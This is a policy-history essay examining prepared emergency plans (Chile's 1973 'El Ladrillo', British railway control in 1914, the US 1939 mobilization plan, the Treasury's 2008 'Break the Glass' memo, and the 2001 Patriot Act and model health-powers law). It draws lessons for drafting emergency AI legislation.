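*El Ladrillo*, which Centro de Estudios Públicos published in 1992, has chapters on education, foreign investment, state-held companies, farming and industry. Its proposals included lower tariffs, widespread privatization and a value-added tax. It presents Allende's government as the last stage of a mistake that began in the 1930s, when Chile started to protect its industries and expand the state. The first chapter argues that the failure of Marxist policy in under three years had created the conditions for a deep correction. Those conditions are close to what Kingdon later called a policy window.

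The foreword says the group approached the problem as technicians and set aside any political constraints a government might face in applying the plan. It also warns that applying only part of the plan could cause serious distortions and even defeat its aims.

### Nineteen months as one plan among several

The economists got into government almost at once. Admiral José Toribio Merino, who handled economic matters for the junta, called in de Castro on September 14 to advise the economy minister, a general. Roberto Kelly, who was close to de Castro, took over the planning office. The officers badly needed help. Gárate Chateau tells of one who pleaded with the defense staff for advice because he had never been a minister, and was told that the person he was asking hadn't been one either.

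For the next year and a half, however, the government mostly followed other advice. Edwards and Montes (2020), in *Milton Friedman in Chile*, describe the Chicago economists as only advisers in this period, while the military leaned toward protection and control and gave senior posts to traditional industrialists. Many officers came from a tradition that expected the state to lead development. Like the economists, they wanted to fight inflation and hand back companies seized under Allende, but they refused to sell industries they considered strategic. The officers' own advisory committee, which reported directly to the junta, excluded the economists. The group's figures were still among the first things the government used, and the finance minister's October 1973 statement on public finances was based on the studies that had gone to opposition members of Congress.

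Then the gradual approach failed. Inflation fell from its 1973 peak of almost 700 percent but was still 369 percent at the end of 1974. The price of copper, Chile's main export, fell while the price of oil rose sharply, and Kelly showed the junta a forecast for 1975 that looked about as bad as 1973. On April 24, 1975, the finance minister, Jorge Cauas, announced a National Recovery Plan with deep cuts across the budget and much slower money creation. Over the next few years, the government also sold most of the banks and more than 500 state-owned companies, and by 1979 it had cut tariffs to a uniform 10 percent.

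Edwards and Montes give two reasons for the economists' rise: gradualism had disappointed the government, and the economists' proposals appeared to fit together. A plan that already covers taxes, trade, prices and industry appeals to officials whose current policy is failing. Gárate Chateau puts more weight on power inside the regime, which would mean the program won partly because it was useful in a dispute among generals. Between 1974 and 1976 the regime replaced almost all the army's generals, removing many who favored a larger state. By backing Cauas, General Augusto Pinochet, who led the junta, also defeated the air force commander, Gustavo Leigh, and other officers who had preferred the slower course.

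Leigh's side also had a plan, but it was much narrower. During 1974 these officers drafted a statute that would have given workers some say in company decisions and allowed limited collective bargaining. Employers thought it gave the state too much power, and the few unions the regime tolerated thought it took away rights they had held before. The statute covered only relations between workers and employers, so it could not compete with the brick as an answer to inflation. It is hard to know whether a complete rival program, ready in September 1973, would have done better, because its supporters would still have lost their posts.

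Contingency planners can learn the most from the delay. A finished text and one or two contacts got the economists into government within days, but their main policies had to wait nineteen months, until a second crisis discredited the alternative. De Castro writes that the plan's first effect was to move almost all of the economists from the universities into public service, where they could defend and revise it. A group that handed over a draft AI law without joining the government would lack that advantage, and officials might adopt the easy clauses in the first week and leave the rest.

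### Friedman's visit and his later remark

Milton Friedman, the Chicago economist whose remark about ideas "lying around" began this line of thought, first went to Chile in March 1975, eighteen months after the coup. He met Pinochet on March 21 for about forty-five minutes and argued for rapid cuts in public spending and money supply growth. He called this a "shock treatment" in a public talk five days later, and repeated the advice in a letter to Pinochet on April 21, three days before Cauas announced the recovery plan. He made the remark about ideas in 1982, nine years after the brick and a year after his second visit, so it could not have inspired the brick.

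Edwards and Montes conclude that Chilean officials were already designing the shock plan before Friedman arrived. Critics including Naomi Klein, whose *The Shock Doctrine* (2007) made the case notorious, have argued instead that Pinochet's government acted at Friedman's behest. Edwards and Montes interviewed several of the economists involved, and they cite a Chilean magazine article from April 1975 that also reported that the planning began before his visit. They also quote Pinochet's reply to Friedman, which said that the advice largely coincided with a plan already in force.

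Much of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer. Sanfuentes, who co-wrote the brick, probably wrote the magazine article. Montes directs the think tank that published the brick, and Edwards discloses that he worked in the mid-1970s at the bank whose foundation had invited Friedman. Their chronology is still more convincing than the claim that a single meeting produced the plan, but Friedman's visit may have helped to win support for it. The hosts also invited a Brazilian economist, Carlos Langoni, to show senior Chilean officers, who greatly admired Brazil, that similar policies could work in Latin America.

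### A plan for whoever holds power

Klein's larger charge does not depend on that meeting. According to The New Republic's *Milton Friedman Met Pinochet*, *The Shock Doctrine* links the regime's terror against citizens to its free-market program. In a 2010 article that Edwards and Montes quote, Klein conceded that the period created enormous wealth, but blamed Friedman's prescriptions for rapid deindustrialization, a tenfold rise in unemployment, and the corruption and debt that caused the 1982 crash.

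The hardship was severe. In 1975 industrial output fell by as much as 28 percent and the economy shrank by about 13 percent. By early 1976 real wages were roughly 40 percent below their 1970 level. Even *The Chicago Boys' Deal With the Devil*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, notes that Friedman had expected a fairly short period of pain, but unemployment stayed very high until the mid-1980s. Workers could do little because the regime had banned strikes and collective bargaining, and its secret police spread fear well beyond organized opponents. Gárate Chateau concludes that the government could not have made such radical changes so quickly without repression.

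The Brooklyn Rail's *The Ratline, Neoliberalism, and the New Right in Chile* (2026) acknowledges that other countries adopted similar policies without a military dictatorship, but calls the dictatorship an "indispensable accelerant" in Chile. The plan's history supports this. In 1970, when the right had an election to win, even some of its candidate's backers wanted to go slowly. A second version of the plan, written later, did not take political constraints into account, and the junta removed those constraints by force.

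Preparing the brick would be open to objection even if every policy in it had been good, because people who plan for a crisis can't choose who will be in power when it comes. A ready plan makes action as easy for a brutal government as for a careful one. The people who write it also can't set conditions on how it is used. The brick's authors asked for all of their plan or none of it, and the officers took the parts they liked. Secrecy made this worse. By de Castro's account, only one author knew who had the document, so the others had no chance to withhold it. Each of them could still refuse to work for the regime, but the regime would have kept the plan. According to Gárate Chateau, most of the Christian Democratic economists had trouble with the regime's repressive measures, while the Chicago group did not.

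In a 1975 letter, Friedman replied to his critics that he approved of neither the military governments of Chile and Brazil nor the communist ones of Russia and Yugoslavia. He complained of a double standard, since nobody had objected to his visits to the communist countries. He thought it was not immoral to give such a regime economic advice if economic improvement seemed likely to help ordinary people and raise the chances of a return to political freedom. Edwards believes the episode bothered him privately, while David Henderson, in Econlib's *Henderson on The Chile Project* (2023), suggests that Friedman may simply have been tired of being attacked over it.

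Defenders of the Chilean economists point mainly to results. The economy grew by almost 6 percent a year from 1986 to 2000, and the elected governments that followed Pinochet in 1990 kept and extended the reforms, even though the military had imprisoned or exiled some of those governments' leaders. Libertad y Desarrollo's *Conversatorio a 50 años Jorge Cauas y la recuperación económica de Chile* (2025) still credits the 1975 program with laying the foundations of the country's economic stability. The economist Joseph Stiglitz instead attributes the later growth to markets combined with proper regulation, and the economist Paul Krugman attributes it to favorable conditions abroad.

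Good results would justify the policies without showing that the plan's authors had any control over the government that carried them out. De Castro more or less concedes this when he credits the outcome largely to Pinochet and the junta and adds, "We were their collaborators."

Americans who draft AI law can write limits into a statute, such as a court hearing or an expiry date, and independent courts can enforce them. The Chilean drafters lacked this protection because the junta had shut down Congress and ruled by force. Limits drafted for an executive order offer much less protection, since the president can strike them out before signing. The president could then use a power to halt dangerous training runs to punish a lab that refused to help with domestic surveillance.

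## Wartime plans for taking over industry: British railways in 1914 and American factories in 1939

Before each world war, officials planned how the state would take charge of private companies at short notice, which is closer to a takeover of AI labs than the policy the Chilean economists wrote for a government. Britain used its plan for the railways as soon as it entered the First World War. In the United States, President Franklin Roosevelt shelved a plan for all of industry within three months of war breaking out in Europe in 1939.

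### A committee of railway managers

The British government had the legal power to take over the railways long before it had a plan for doing so. Section 16 of the Regulation of the Forces Act 1871 let it take control by Order in Council, a formal decision ministers can issue without a new vote in Parliament. Many separate companies owned the network. According to *A Popular History of The Great War*, the power was meant to let the government use their lines, locomotives and staff as one unit to move troops, stores and food.

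By 1909 the army and the railway companies had worked out timetables for moving troops to defend the country, but nobody was responsible for controlling all rail traffic. Concern about food and fuel supplies prompted the push for such control. *Civilian Specialists at War*, a history of Britain's transport experts, describes how the ship owner Sir Frederic Bolton warned the prime minister in 1909 that a war with Germany could divert trade from the North Sea ports to others that were not equipped for it. London received about eight million tons of coal a year by sea, mostly from the north-east coast, and about as much again by rail. If the ships stopped, the railways would have to carry both. In January 1911 an official committee asked the general managers of the main railway companies whether they could supply the country if every port from Hull around to Portsmouth were closed.

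That August, the managers replied that without arrangements in place, London would soon face famine prices. They recommended that the government make them a permanent committee with authority over the whole network in an emergency. Officials seem to have been checking the legal position at about the same time, since a government file from that month in The National Archives, *Regulations of the Forces Act 1871 S.16; National Defence Act 1888 S.4*, covers the state's wartime powers over railway traffic.

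The Railway Executive Committee was formed in November 1912, with a minister as its nominal chairman. He told the first meeting that the government "had no idea of running the railways themselves." It wanted the power to give binding instructions, while the managers would control the system. A second board brought the managers together with officials senior enough to decide most matters on the spot, so the two sides settled many questions before the war. In May 1913, for example, the managers asked for an office with direct telephone lines to the government departments and to each railway, and the work was nearly complete by November. Much of a runbook for an AI emergency would consist of mundane details like this.

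### Control first, payment later

On the night of August 4, 1914, the government announced that it was taking control of the railways, effective immediately. According to Hansard (1914), the official record of parliamentary debates, the responsible minister, Walter Runciman, told Parliament three weeks later that the companies still managed their own lines, subject to instructions sent through the committee. He said the government was not yet paying for the services it received.

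The railway companies were therefore working for the state before it had announced what it would pay them. On August 5 they had told customers that they would not be liable for delay, damage or loss caused by wartime disruption to trains. A member of Parliament complained that they were refusing responsibility even for stolen goods. Runciman replied that claims unrelated to the disruption would be handled as usual.

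According to a later minister (Hansard, 1920), the government negotiated the compensation with the executive committee, and each company then accepted it. So the managers who ran the network for the state also bargained with the state on behalf of the network's owners. It is unclear from one of the minister's answers whether some talks began before the war, but the first public notice of the terms dates from September 1914.

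Under the agreement, the companies carried government traffic without charge, and the government guaranteed them the equivalent of their 1913 net receipts for the whole war, making up any shortfall (Hansard 1936). This passed much of the cost of higher wages to the public. In 1917 each company paid one-sixteenth of its railwaymen's war bonus (Hansard 1917). The rest counted as a working expense of all the companies together, which reduced the net receipts that the government had promised to make up. The companies therefore presumably had less reason to resist a pay rise.

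Bargaining continued after the original agreement. In March 1915 a member of Parliament asked whether the House of Commons would have to approve any change that increased the guarantee. Runciman answered that the question did not arise because the change under discussion would not raise the scale of compensation (Hansard, 1915). By 1919 the government was also allowing the companies interest on capital spending that had become productive since the start of the war. Hansard (1919) describes this as the only change in principle.

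State control lasted until 1921. Tarran writes that by then a return to the old arrangement could not by itself have solved the industry's problems, and that a system requiring state intervention and cooperation replaced the earlier competition and regulation. The planners of 1912 had settled who would give orders on the first day, but they left the price to be negotiated during the war, and left until afterward the decision about in what form the companies would get their railways back.

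### One administrator over American industry

The United States had mobilized its factories so badly in the First World War that its troops fought largely with French and British munitions. In 1920 Congress therefore made the assistant secretary of war responsible for planning how industry would supply the next war. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman, 1996) traces the Industrial Mobilization Plans that followed in 1930, 1933, 1936 and 1939. The plans centered on "M-Day," the first day of mobilization, which the planners expected to coincide with a declaration of war. New agencies would then take control of prices, wages, labor, production and trade. By 1939 the plan placed all of these agencies under a single administrator of war resources. The 1933 version came with seven bills ready for Congress, much like the draft laws that AI safety advocates want to have ready.

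Organized labor had almost no part in this work. *War Department Labor Planning*, a chapter in the Army's official history, says the planners consulted unions only between 1929 and 1931. The planners saw workers mainly as a factor in production and looked to industrialists for advice. A Senate committee investigating the arms trade warned in 1936 that a war might bring "actual operating dictatorship, under military control." Pacifists and Marxists called the plan a blueprint for fascism, and more moderate critics assumed the Army intended to draft workers into factories.

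The War Department responded by removing some of the provisions that unions disliked and then making most of the plan secret. Anyone could buy the 18-page main text of the 1939 plan for ten cents, according to the catalog entry for Johnson and McCarran (1939), but the detailed annexes stayed secret. The planners said they needed to keep revising the annexes, and they warned in the labor annex that pacifists might misrepresent its contents.

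Parts of that annex might have reassured the unions. It gave them seats on an advisory council, reserved a deputy administrator's post for someone from organized labor, and said that no military body should control workers. It also proposed to suspend some labor protections in wartime and delay strikes. Workers already suspected that the Army had moved its harshest ideas into secret documents, and because the annex was secret, the department could not show them the concessions.

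### The War Resources Board

In August 1939 Louis Johnson, the assistant secretary of war, got Roosevelt's approval for a board of prominent civilians to review the plan. Edward Stettinius, the chairman of U.S. Steel, led the board. Its other members came from General Motors, the telephone company AT&T, the retailer Sears, an investment bank, the Brookings Institution and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and no one on the board represented labor or farming.

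Roosevelt had approved only a review, but Johnson announced that in an emergency the War Resources Board would become the agency at the center of the plan. In effect, he had named the people who would run the wartime economy before Roosevelt had agreed to put anyone in charge of it. Draper (1939), an attack from the socialist left, highlighted an official statement that the board would turn into "an executive agency of the government with broad powers."

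On August 30 Roosevelt told the board that it might instead become one of six or seven divisions of an advisory commission, and that he would coordinate the divisions himself. On September 8, while the board was still at work, he signed an order allowing him to create an office for emergency management within his executive office whenever a national emergency threatened.

The board's report, finished in October, partly accommodated Roosevelt. Under the revised plan, the proposed war resources administration would no longer coordinate other agencies but would still be the main operating agency. Roosevelt thanked the members, shelved the report, and told them on November 24 that their work was done. The government classified the report.

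### Why Roosevelt put the plan aside

The official histories give several explanations. *Preparing for Defense*, a chapter of the Bureau of the Budget's 1946 history of the wartime administration, stresses the plan's reliance on a single administrator. It says that giving one person such powers would have been "virtual abdication by the President," who would have struggled to control defense strategy and foreign economic policy. It adds that the plan would have given the armed forces more influence over government than seemed desirable or politically wise. It also criticizes the plan for dealing only in generalities about how to organize the government.

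The Army's historians mention the abdication argument but think another reason is more likely. Adopting a plan designed for the eve of war would have meant admitting that war was coming, at a time when most Americans wanted to stay out. Johnson (1993), in *The Army Industrial College and Mobilization Planning Between the Wars*, likewise attributes the failure to the country's gradual slide into war, which left the planners without a clear M-Day.

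Domestic politics also counted against the plan. According to a mid-1980s study by the consulting firm TASC, the board wanted temporary agencies staffed by businessmen to manage the war effort, bypassing departments led by Roosevelt's supporters. The board also suggested considering the removal of labor laws that unions had recently won. Gropman adds that Roosevelt needed labor, farmers and his own New Deal supporters for the 1940 election, and could not risk being seen to back a plan they opposed.

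These explanations are compatible, but later events favor the one about power. In May 1940, as German armies overran Western Europe, some prominent people in both parties urged Roosevelt to use the plan. Members of his staff advised against it, dismissing many of the war plans as little more than student exercises. Although the danger was now obvious, Roosevelt still declined to appoint a single administrator. Instead, he revived an advisory commission under a 1916 law, with seven advisers who each handled one field and in practice reported to him. Sidney Hillman, a union leader, handled employment. Stettinius was also an adviser, so Roosevelt was apparently willing to use the board's chairman as long as the chairman worked under him. *The Corporate Liberals, the War Resources Board, and Industrial Mobilization Planning* (2017) is also part of a study that places such businessmen among those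 who had accepted long-term collaboration with the government during the New Deal. That makes personal distrust a weaker explanation than the powers the plan would have given an administrator.

The improvised system worked slowly. Gropman counts four mobilization agencies that failed before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. In May 1943 Roosevelt created the Office of War Mobilization, a central coordinator like the one in the prewar plans. He was able to choose its head himself and decide when to create it.

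### Where the two plans differed

Unlike the British plan, which needed no new law, the American plan needed a great deal of new legislation. Roosevelt doubted that Congress would pass it, and feared that asking in an election year would produce a partisan fight and perhaps tighter restrictions on him. When he revived the advisory commission, he told the public that he was using something "ready and planned for a long, long time" under an existing statute. That plan was older and weaker, but he could use it the same day. A president facing an AI emergency might likewise use the Defense Production Act, even if better bills had been drafted but not passed.

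The railway companies had also helped design their own takeover. Their managers proposed the controlling committee, sat on it and kept running the trains, and the guarantee later protected the companies' profits. American business was much less willing, and a few executives on a board could not consent for the rest. Fifteen years of contact with military planners had changed few minds, and manufacturers who remembered the boom and bust of the last war did not want to repeat it.

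The leaders' interests differed even more. British ministers gained the power to give the railways binding orders and gave up only a job they did not want, while Roosevelt would have given up control over much of his own government.

Both countries planned partly in public and partly in secret, so secrecy distinguishes the two cases less clearly. In Britain the 1871 act was public, while the military and the companies worked out the detailed movements in private. The Americans published their plans for years, attracted fierce criticism and then hid the details. Hiding them did not end the criticism or win over the president. The British, though, had the private agreement of the people who would have to carry out the plan.

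A finished plan can therefore fail because the person who must sign it objects to the people it would empower. Two cases cannot show how often that happens, especially when they differ in many other ways. Britain went to war on a definite day, while the United States moved toward war gradually over two years. TASC describes three rejected mobilization plans, but two of them belong to the 1939 episode. The third dates from 1948, when President Harry Truman refused to let an advisory board on mobilization give itself a managing role. These examples suggest that planners tend to reserve a central role for themselves and that presidents notice when they do so.

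For AI safety advocates, the risk is greatest in proposals about who should be in charge. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a board with binding authority over a government AI project, which would limit the president much as the war resources administrator would have.

Less political parts of the American plan lasted better. By 1940 the planners had surveyed 30,000 firms that could supply the Army, and more than 90 percent of the ordnance contracts negotiated during the war went to firms surveyed in the 1920s and 1930s. The surveys may not fully explain this, since the planners probably started with the firms most likely to win contracts anyway. TASC still concluded that peacetime planners should concentrate on work that would be useful under any leader or organization. For an AI emergency, that work might include keeping a current list of large computing clusters and testing a way to confirm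 that a training run has stopped.

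## The US Treasury's 2008 plan for rescuing the banks

Unlike Roosevelt's mobilization plan, which he inherited from the War Department, the US Treasury's plan for a banking collapse began with the official who would have to use it, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson. In early 2008 he told his staff to work out what the government could do if the financial system came close to failing, and two of them wrote a memo that became known as "Break the Glass." That October, Congress passed a law giving the Treasury $700 billion. The memo is a clear example of quiet preparation inside a government, but the parts of the law that most resemble what AI safety advocates want, such as outside oversight, don't seem to have come from it.

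### Ten pages of options

The Treasury had very little power of its own. According to Alvarez, Baxter and Hoyt's *The Legal Authorities Framing the Government's Response* (2018), the president could temporarily close all the banks, and the Treasury controlled a currency stabilization fund of about $50 billion. No federal agency could buy banks' bad assets or invest in a bank, although the governments of Britain, Switzerland and France could.

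Paulson had expected some kind of crisis since taking office in July 2006. In the Miller Center's *Financial Crisis of 2008 Oral History*, he recalls warning President George W. Bush that summer that a crisis was overdue. He named hedge funds and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets) as possible causes but did not mention mortgages. He still thinks the planning that followed was valuable because it got the Treasury and the financial regulators used to working together.

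According to *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (Jester, Nason and Norton, 2018), an account by three people who worked on the rescue at the Treasury, Paulson asked for emergency options in February 2008. Phillip Swagel, an assistant secretary at the time, dates the first written list to March, when the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed. He and a colleague, Neel Kashkari, wrote the list as a memo. According to *The Financial Crisis* (Swagel, 2009), the memo went through more than a dozen versions in March and April as they discussed it within the Treasury and with the Federal Reserve.

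The memo addressed a shortage of bank capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Under its four options, the government could buy the banks' bad mortgage assets, insure them, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages into government-guaranteed loans. One outside estimate put US financial institutions' losses on mortgage securities at $250 billion, and Swagel and Kashkari proposed a $500 billion fund. In Marketplace's *The man in charge of TARP* (2018), Kashkari says the memo was ten pages long, with "No details just concepts."

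Paulson took the two authors to see Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, in April, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*. Bernanke and Paulson thought the plan was reasonable and set it aside. Nobody in Congress appears to have seen it. After Bear Stearns collapsed, Paulson and Bernanke did ask Barney Frank, the Democrat who led the House committee on banking, whether they could get emergency powers. By Paulson's account, Frank said they could only if they came to Congress and predicted a catastrophe in which Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, would fail. Paulson believed that saying this would itself have brought Lehman down.

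The economy was still growing that spring, and Swagel thought it "unimaginable" that Congress would give a Treasury secretary such a fund. He thought it even less likely that the Treasury could have the fund without having to use it at once. Jester and colleagues add that asking publicly and being refused might have caused the collapse the Treasury wanted to prevent. The officials could therefore propose their plan only when the system was about to fail, and Swagel admits that by then it might have been too late.

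### Three pages on a Saturday

Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday, September 15, 2008, and the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG the next day. A large money market fund, a type of fund savers treated much like a bank account, then fell below its promised value of a dollar a share. Investors pulled money out of similar funds, and large companies told the Treasury they were struggling to borrow.

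On the night of September 17, Treasury and Federal Reserve staff held a series of calls to work out a response. Swagel writes that the main options were familiar from the spring. The next evening Paulson and Bernanke asked congressional leaders for authority to buy bad assets, and on Saturday, September 20, the Treasury sent over a three-page bill. (Jester and colleagues give September 18 as the date of the proposal, which was the day of the meeting.)

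The bill would have given the Treasury $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets over two years, on whatever terms the secretary chose. Section 3 required the secretary to consider financial stability and taxpayer protection, and section 4 required reports to Congress. Section 8 made the secretary's decisions "nonreviewable" by any court or agency.

Later accounts often confuse this bill with the April memo. CNNMoney's *Paulson's 3-page plea for $700B* calls the bill Paulson's "break the glass" plan. A blog post by alfredkewl (2013), in *CNBC*, dates the meeting with Bernanke to April 15 and calls the memo "the basis for the TARP proposal." TARP is the Troubled Asset Relief Program, which the law created. That description of the memo is fair if it refers to the idea of buying bad assets, which Paulson had preferred since the spring.

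The bill's text, however, was new. The memo was ten pages of concepts rather than a draft law, and it had four options where the bill had one. A timeline that Swagel reproduces from Kashkari's 2009 testimony places the drafting of the legislation after Lehman and AIG failed. The sum had also changed. Kashkari says the officials wanted as much authority as they could get, and Paulson judged how much Congress might accept.

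### Defeat and passage

Swagel says the Treasury meant the three pages only as a starting point, but later considered their brevity a communications mistake. Euromoney's *The lack of detail that helped scupper the Treasury bail-out* notes that the plan left unclear whether the Treasury would buy assets at auction or pay the higher values at which many banks still listed them. Paying more would help the banks but give taxpayers a bad deal, and the two methods were hard to combine.

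Paulson and Bernanke testified on September 23 and 24. Negotiators reached agreement late on September 27, and the next day congressional leaders announced a revised plan of 110 pages and 45 sections, according to CCH. On September 29, the House rejected it by 228 votes to 205. The S&P 500 stock index fell 8.8 percent that day, losing more than $1 trillion in value.

Kashkari, who watched the vote from the gallery, says members had reported that calls from the public were 99 to 1 against the bill. After the market fell, the calls were closer to evenly split. The Senate passed a new version 74 to 25 on October 1. It included unrelated provisions, such as incentives for energy production and extensions of expiring tax breaks. The House approved this version 263 to 171 on October 3, and Bush signed it the same day.

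The bill gained 58 votes in the House between Monday and Friday. It is hard to tell how many came from fear of another crash and how many from the added provisions. The failure of Lehman and the near-failure of AIG had not been enough to pass the bill. In Kingdon's terms, the policy window opened fully only after Congress's refusal had done visible damage.

### From bad mortgages to bank shares

The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 18 percent in the week after the law passed. The Treasury had been designing auctions for the bad assets, but it had more than 20,000 mortgage securities to price and probably could not have run the first small test until December. Buying bank shares was faster. Jester and colleagues estimated that each dollar invested in a bank would also support between $8 and $12 of lending, while a dollar spent on bad assets would buy only a dollar of assets.

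Treasury staff worked out most of the terms between October 9 and October 13, the day the heads of the nine largest banks came to the Treasury and accepted the investments. The government set aside $250 billion for banks of all sizes. It bought shares that carried almost no voting rights and paid a 5 percent dividend for five years and 9 percent afterward. The terms were generous because the Treasury had no legal power to force a healthy bank to take its money. On November 12, Paulson announced that he would not buy the bad assets at all.

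The switch was legal because the final law had a second, much broader definition of a troubled asset. It covered "any other financial instrument" whose purchase the secretary, after consulting the Federal Reserve's chairman, considered necessary for financial stability. Swagel denies that the original proposal was a trick. He says Paulson meant to buy bad assets, and that a request to buy bank shares would have won no Republican votes in the House. It is believable that Paulson meant this on September 20, but he had changed his mind by the final vote. Jester and colleagues write that during the negotiations Paulson told Bush the government would probably have to invest in the banks. Members of the House may therefore have voted for a plan that Paulson already expected to change.

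The April memo was useful when Paulson's first choice became impractical within days, because it already contained the alternative. The Chilean economists of 1973, by contrast, had avoided offering a range of choices for fear of causing confusion. The memo gave much less help with running a program. Kashkari, whom Paulson put in charge of the rescue, first guessed that he would need about a dozen staff, but six months later he had hired 140.

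### Where the oversight came from

In the September bill, the Treasury offered to report to Congress but asked for immunity from review. The law that passed gave oversight roles to a new special inspector general, a congressional panel, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. Swagel calls this oversight a "counterreaction" to the original proposal. Treasury staff were soon saying that more people would oversee the program than run it.

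During the bargaining, members of Congress cared most about limiting executives' pay, though Swagel says they settled for fairly modest restrictions. Congressional staff insisted that the Treasury receive warrants, which are rights to buy a company's shares later at a set price, so that taxpayers would gain if a rescued firm recovered. They also wanted to stop firms from making an easy profit by reselling assets to the government. The law let the Treasury use the first $350 billion of the $700 billion without another decision by Congress, but Congress kept a say over the rest.

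It's not clear whether anyone had prepared these provisions in advance. Swagel doesn't identify who in Congress wrote each one, and as a Treasury official he may not have known what committee staff had in their files. The text grew from three pages to 110 in eight days, which suggests improvisation. But the drafters did not have to invent every part. Most large federal departments already had an inspector general, and the Government Accountability Office already existed. The government had also just set a precedent for taking a stake in rescued companies by acquiring rights to about 80 percent of the shares in AIG and in the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Congress probably assembled the safeguards quickly from these existing models, and could insist on them because the Treasury needed its votes.

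Haste caused some practical problems. The program was meant to get bad securities away from banks, but the rule against resale profits would have stopped a hedge fund from buying them from a bank and later selling them to the Treasury at a gain. The warrants made auctions harder, because a bidder would be selling both a security and a claim on its own future shares. They made much more sense when the Treasury bought bank shares. By contrast, a provision to help homeowners assumed that the government would own mortgages and could ease their terms, so it became much less useful when the Treasury stopped planning to buy them.

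Congress's control over the money was more effective than it might have looked. By early November, Treasury officials doubted that Congress would release the second $350 billion. They concluded that they needed a clear set of programs to justify the request and would have to spend $50 billion of the money on preventing foreclosures, which Paulson had not wanted to fund from the program. The oversight panel had less influence over the Treasury's choices. In a report six months after the law passed, the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009) asked, as it had in its first report, what the Treasury's strategy was.

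A comparable control for AI might release computing power or funds to a government project in stages, with Congress able to withhold the next stage. Advocates would also have to write provisions that still applied if the government changed its plan. For example, a rule requiring tests before a model's public release would have no effect if the government took over the lab and kept the model for its own use.

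### Whether secrecy helped

The best argument for secrecy is that publishing the memo could have started a panic. Even a cautiously worded Treasury document about a possible collapse of the banking system, discussed with the central bank, would have alarmed investors. The officials faced the same difficulty when they finally spoke in public. Paulson wanted to reassure the markets, while members of Congress wanted him to frighten voters into accepting the bill. He recalls the Democratic congressman Rahm Emanuel telling him, "You've got your market, and we've got ours."

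Secrecy only delayed this alarm. In September Paulson and Bernanke had to tell Congress that the economy was in terrible danger, and Swagel thinks the way they proposed the program must have contributed to the sudden fall in spending that followed. Alvarez and colleagues, who were the chief lawyers at the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and its New York branch, argue that emergency powers created during a crisis typically come too late, and that creating them beforehand is cheaper and more effective. The economist René Stulz, in a comment published with Swagel's paper, says regulators and the Treasury had ample time to act between August 2007 and Lehman's failure, but he does not dispute Swagel's view that Congress would have refused many of the measures.

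Paulson did ask publicly for one emergency power, requesting authority on July 13, 2008 to lend to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and buy their shares. He hoped that having this authority would reassure investors enough that he would never have to use it. Congress passed the law within 17 days, but investors kept selling the companies' shares, and by September 7 the government had taken control of both. The request did not cause an immediate collapse, but it did not restore confidence either. Congress was able to grant a standby power before a complete failure, though the two companies' troubles were already public and the banks' were less visible.

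Surprise doesn't fully explain the hostility in Congress either. Dan Meyer, who handled relations with Congress for the White House, remembers Republican senators asking Paulson what they needed to do, while many House Republicans told him not to ask for their votes. Both groups had the same short notice. Meyer says a large group in the House did not want to vote for a bailout, and seeing the memo earlier would probably not have changed their minds. Personal contacts helped more. Paulson's team had negotiated a tax-cut package with leaders of both parties in January 2008, and his aide Kevin Fromer thinks the trust this built made a difference in the fall.

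Between April and September, the Treasury could have expanded the memo into a full bill, with limits on the secretary's power and several ways of supporting the banks, without showing it to anyone outside the government. Paulson would then not have had to begin by asking Congress for $700 billion and exemption from court review, though members who opposed any bailout might still have objected.

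## Emergency powers drafted around September 2001: the Patriot Act and the model health law

Congress wrote the safeguards in the Treasury's rescue law within days. Two texts from the fall of 2001 show more about where such safeguards come from, because very different people drafted them at almost the same time. After the attacks of September 11, the Justice Department put together a bill of surveillance powers, some of which officials had wanted for years, and Congress enacted most of it as the USA PATRIOT Act. In October, after someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and news organizations, a group of law professors published the Model State Emergency Health Powers Act, a draft law on what a governor may do in an epidemic. Legislators in most states introduced some version of it, and AI safety advocates want to have the same kind of draft ready.

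### Old requests in a new bill

Several powers in the Patriot Act had been used or proposed before the September 2001 attacks. A roving wiretap, for example, follows a person from phone to phone instead of covering a single line. Police had used roving wiretaps in ordinary criminal cases since the mid-1980s, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Letting PATRIOT Act Provisions Expire Would Be Irresponsible*, but national security agents could not use them until 2001. The Clinton administration asked for broader wiretap powers after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, but Congress left them out of the antiterrorism law it passed the next year. In 2000 the administration proposed that court orders letting investigators record whom a person contacts should also cover the internet and be valid nationwide, but Congress didn't pass that either.

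In the week after the attacks, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Policy, led by Viet Dinh, collected requests from prosecutors and the FBI and turned them into a bill. Attorney General John Ashcroft presented it to congressional leaders on September 19. Senator Patrick Leahy, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, negotiated one version with the administration, while the House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a more cautious one. On October 12 House leaders replaced their committee's bill with a text much closer to the Senate's and passed it the same day. The final version passed the House 357 to 66 and the Senate 98 to 1, and President Bush signed it on October 26, forty-five days after the attacks.

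The Association of College & Research Libraries' *Washington Hotline* described the Patriot Act as only modestly changed from Ashcroft's proposal. *The Making of the USA PATRIOT Act I* notes that legal scholars commonly say the administration rushed the act through Congress without the usual procedure. But Congress made some important changes. Ashcroft's draft would have let the government hold certain noncitizens indefinitely without charge, while the final law gave it seven days to bring charges or begin deportation. Congress also set an expiry date for some of the surveillance powers.

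### Principles without a bill

Civil liberties groups reacted about as quickly as the Justice Department. More than 150 organizations, 300 law professors and 40 computer scientists endorsed a statement of ten principles, reproduced in In Defense of Freedom's *Over Forty Groups Send Letter to Congress on 9-11 Commission Recommendations*. The statement affirmed the right of peaceful dissent and urged faith in the Constitution. The coalition explicitly took no position on specific legislation, which presumably made it easier to sign up so many groups but gave members of Congress no text to insert into a bill.

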